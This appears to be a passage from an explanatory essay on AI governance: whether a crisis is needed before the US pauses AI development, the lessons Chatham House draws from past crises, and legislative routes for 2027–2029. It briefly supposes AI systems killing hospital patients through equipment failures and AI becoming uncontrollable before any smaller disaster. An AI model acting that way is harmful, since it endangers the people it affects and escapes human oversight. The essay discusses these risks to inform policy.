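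### Whether a shock is needed

Wiblin thinks a further shock is probably necessary to change Trump's mind or win enough votes to override him. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about international rules in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British policy institute Chatham House. They think current rivalries make binding agreements close to impossible, and that rapid progress may become feasible only when the consequences of inaction become too serious to ignore.

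Others think it is a mistake to wait. "We cannot wait for disaster to strike", said Don Beyer, the Democratic congressman who led the September letter (Common Dreams, *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*). Some campaigners for a pause also object to people on their own side hoping for a warning shot. They find the hope callous and doubt that a warning shot would work. In one of their hypothetical examples, an AI system that controls hospital equipment kills several thousand intensive-care patients. Hospitals report the deaths one at a time and blame power cuts or faulty updates. By the time investigators find the cause, most people have settled on another explanation or lost interest. These campaigners think people will recognise a warning only if somebody has already explained the danger to them.

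An incident counts as a warning shot only if it causes much less harm than the disaster it points to, so sceptics can cite the limited harm as evidence that the danger was small. For example, people could see the Hugging Face breach as either a near miss or a badly designed test that did little damage.

A more hopeful argument is that concern can build without a disaster. Worry about AI has grown quickly since the start of 2026, and supporters of this view say that politicians have more to fear from AI than from most hazards, such as oil spills, because a single AI incident could in principle kill everyone, politicians included. They compare AI with nuclear weapons, whose importance governments understood before anyone had detonated one. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because governments that understood the bomb's importance tried to build it first.

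These positions conflict less than they appear to, because their supporters often have different policies in mind. The events of 2026 suggest that even without mass casualties, concern can grow enough to support testing and shutdown laws, but they give much less reason to expect enough concern for an AI pause. A pause seems more likely than those laws to require a shock, though the Sputnik case shows that a shock could also make a pause less likely.

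Waiting for an event to prompt a pause is riskiest if AI could become uncontrollable before it causes a smaller disaster, and less risky if serious accidents come first and engineers can learn from each one, as air crash investigators do. Some opponents of a pause expect accidents to come first, and argue that researchers cannot make AI safe without experience of it in use. Nobody can yet show which will happen first.

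### What Chatham House found in three crises

Wilkinson and colleagues compared the financial crisis of 2007–08, WannaCry and COVID-19. They chose cases that prompted different kinds of response, and relied on published material and interviews with crisis experts.

The financial crisis brought the most new regulation. Central banks and finance ministries already had emergency powers, understood how failing banks endangered each other, and faced the same crisis in every major economy. They acted quickly, and governments later agreed on stricter capital rules and created the Financial Stability Board to watch for new dangers. Countries with little influence in those negotiations had to accept rules that others had written.

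The WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. A researcher stopped it that evening by registering a web address. Britain strengthened its arrangements for cyber emergencies, but little changed internationally, because no international body had the authority or a prepared procedure to respond. COVID-19 did far more harm, yet it led only to a weak international system. Governments disputed where the virus came from, many people distrusted experts, and the World Health Organization could not enforce its advice.

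From these cases the paper draws four factors that affect whether a crisis leads to effective rules:

- Framing: do people see a shared danger or an isolated failure?
- Authority: can somebody whom others accept as legitimate take quick decisions?
- Institutional pathways: do laws, forums or emergency procedures already exist?
- Incentives: do the main players have reason to keep the new rules once the crisis has passed?

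Wilkinson and her co-authors think an event is most likely to bring lasting change if it harms all the major powers about equally. The imaginary blackout would fail that condition because it hits only the United States. A simultaneous failure of banks in New York, London and Shanghai would meet it, as long as nobody could plausibly blame one of the three countries.

Three cases are too few to show that these factors caused the outcomes, and the paper doesn't argue for a pause or any other policy. Its examples also point towards measures milder than a pause. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, governments adopted two conventions within five months, helped by an existing international atomic agency. The conventions required countries to report nuclear accidents and set up ways for them to help each other, but did not close any reactors.

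### Preparing before the crisis

The Chatham House paper recommends drafting agreements that governments can take "off the shelf". Its model is the 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. American officials had a full draft years before countries agreed to the amendment, which cuts back on a group of gases called HFCs. An AI agreement would also need its main duties settled early, with separate parts that governments could match to the crisis. It would need "red lines" too, which are risks that governments agree in advance not to accept.

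Other recommendations concern the first hours of an emergency. AI safety institutes, which mostly test and advise, would get a formal role in crisis response. Governments would define the conditions that trigger their emergency powers, and courts could review how governments used them. Developers would build shutdown mechanisms, diplomats would set up private channels between rival governments, and allied countries would practise jointly investigating an incident and announcing its cause. Most of these measures would help a pause, since officials would know sooner what had happened and how to stop it. But they could also make a pause seem unnecessary, because a government that can quickly shut down one system has less reason to halt them all.

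American examples also suggest that it helps to prepare policy before a crisis. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, an essay on how advocates could influence policy after an AI crisis, gives three. The 2008 bank rescue started from a three-page Treasury proposal that originated months before the worst of the crisis. The Patriot Act of 2001 drew on surveillance proposals that officials had earlier failed to pass, and became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September. After spies hid malicious code in software from the company SolarWinds, Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents that drew on recommendations a commission had published nine months before the hack became known. That law took about 15 months, so legislation prompted by a crisis does not always have to pass while the news is fresh.

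The essay acknowledges that all three proposals came from inside government. A campaign group's excellent draft may still lose to a Treasury official's rough one. The lack of a draft for a pause in any executive department is therefore a bigger handicap than the flaws in the Sanders bill. The essay suggests that outsiders spend years getting to know congressional staff and keep their proposals short enough for negotiators to use.

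### Wiblin's plan for the new Congress

Some events that could open a window are scheduled, so advocates can prepare for them without predicting a disaster. Wiblin proposes four ways for the Congress that meets in January 2027 to act on AI despite the president's opposition.

Wiblin would start with measures that are already popular in both parties. One would require companies to secure their model weights against theft by foreign governments before training more powerful models. Wiblin presents this as a security measure, but it is also a conditional halt, because a company that failed to secure its weights would have to stop. Legislators could vote for the bill out of concern about China. It is probably the most realistic way for Congress to establish that government may interrupt training. However, the halt would end for each company as soon as its security was good enough, even if its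 models were dangerous in other ways.

His second route is must-pass legislation, such as the annual defence bill and the bills that fund the government. He would use it to pay for a larger federal AI testing body. Congress takes up these bills every year, and presidents find them awkward to veto. But negotiators settle the contents in private, and any party leader can usually remove a controversial item, so a pause provision would be hard to keep in the final bill. Congress could also use the renewal of the Defense Production Act to say clearly whether the president may restrict AI training in an emergency, which would reduce the legal weakness of a short halt.

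The other two routes are confirmations and hearings. Senators can reject nominees for posts that deal with AI, and committees can question company staff under oath. Wiblin wants to know which models the leading companies are training, how much computing power they are using, and whether any company has withheld safety test results because they were so bad. The Democratic majority can do these things without Republican votes or the president's signature. A damaging answer could also become the kind of disclosure that drew attention in September, but made to a committee that can act on it.

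Wiblin does not think these routes are enough. He wants AI development to slow down while models are around the human level, and he wants advocates to write good laws for use after the next shock. He expects the debate then to be less technical than in 2026, with angrier voters and less informed legislators. Interfering with AI companies might become popular in itself, and he guesses that the slogan will be "ban superintelligence". If he is right, such a window may make a permanent ban easier to pass than a temporary pause, and supporters of a pause would have to decide whether to accept a ban instead.

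### The House caucus as a rapid-response group

The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which House members launched on 19 November, could shorten the delay between an incident and a response. When an AI system fails or is compromised, the caucus plans to bring together developers, independent experts and officials to brief lawmakers (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). Lau and colleagues add that the caucus will use members' contacts in the intelligence agencies to help establish what caused an incident. Seven of its 26 founding members are Republicans.

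This could have made a difference in July 2026, when the facts about the Hugging Face breach took six weeks to come out. But a caucus is an informal group and cannot compel testimony or send a bill to the floor. It would depend on developers for much of its information, at least at first, and they have good reason to describe a failure as limited and already fixed. Its members also prefer targeted measures, so the caucus would probably help a testing or shutdown bill more than a pause.

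### The 2028 election and an understanding with China

The 2028 elections could remove the presidential veto as an obstacle. A new president who had campaigned for a pause could ask for a law in the first months of 2029, when presidents usually have the most influence over Congress. The primaries matter more than election day, because candidates commit to policies while competing for their party's voters. The main drawback is that 2029 may be too late for the pause supporters want if AI research is fully automated before then. Wiblin cites growing evidence that this could happen as early as 2027.

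An understanding with China would weaken the most common argument in Washington against a pause. Wilkinson and colleagues are pessimistic about reaching such an understanding for now. They think the United States sees no reason to bind its industry by treaty, and that China cannot accept inspections of confidential models and training.

The Cold War is a slightly more encouraging example. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and, within ten months, signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Negotiators had been working on a test ban since 1958, so much of the policy was ready. They left out underground tests largely because they were the hardest to detect from abroad. Two governments that wanted to limit AI quickly might likewise begin with what each could check without the other's help, such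 as the construction of very large data centres, and leave smaller training runs for later.

### Forecasts

Forecasters publish far more estimates of when AI will reach a given ability than of whether a government will stop it. In August 2026, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare discussed why the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt a set of policies called Plan A. His estimate covers only that plan, and a government could pause AI development without adopting it.

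The other predictions are less specific. In March 2026, Wilkinson and colleagues wrote that the level of attention to AI "does seem set to change in the next 24 months". Within about six months it had changed a good deal in Washington, although the deadlock between governments remained. After the November election, Wiblin wrote of a situation in which the willingness to act "can predictably soon be 10 or 100 times greater". He did not give a date or say how he would measure willingness, so nobody can check the prediction. A more useful forecast would give the probability that, before a stated date, a government will legally require at least one developer to stop a training run. It would also give the probability of this happening if an AI incident kills people first. The difference between the two probabilities would show how much the forecaster thinks a pause depends on a disaster.
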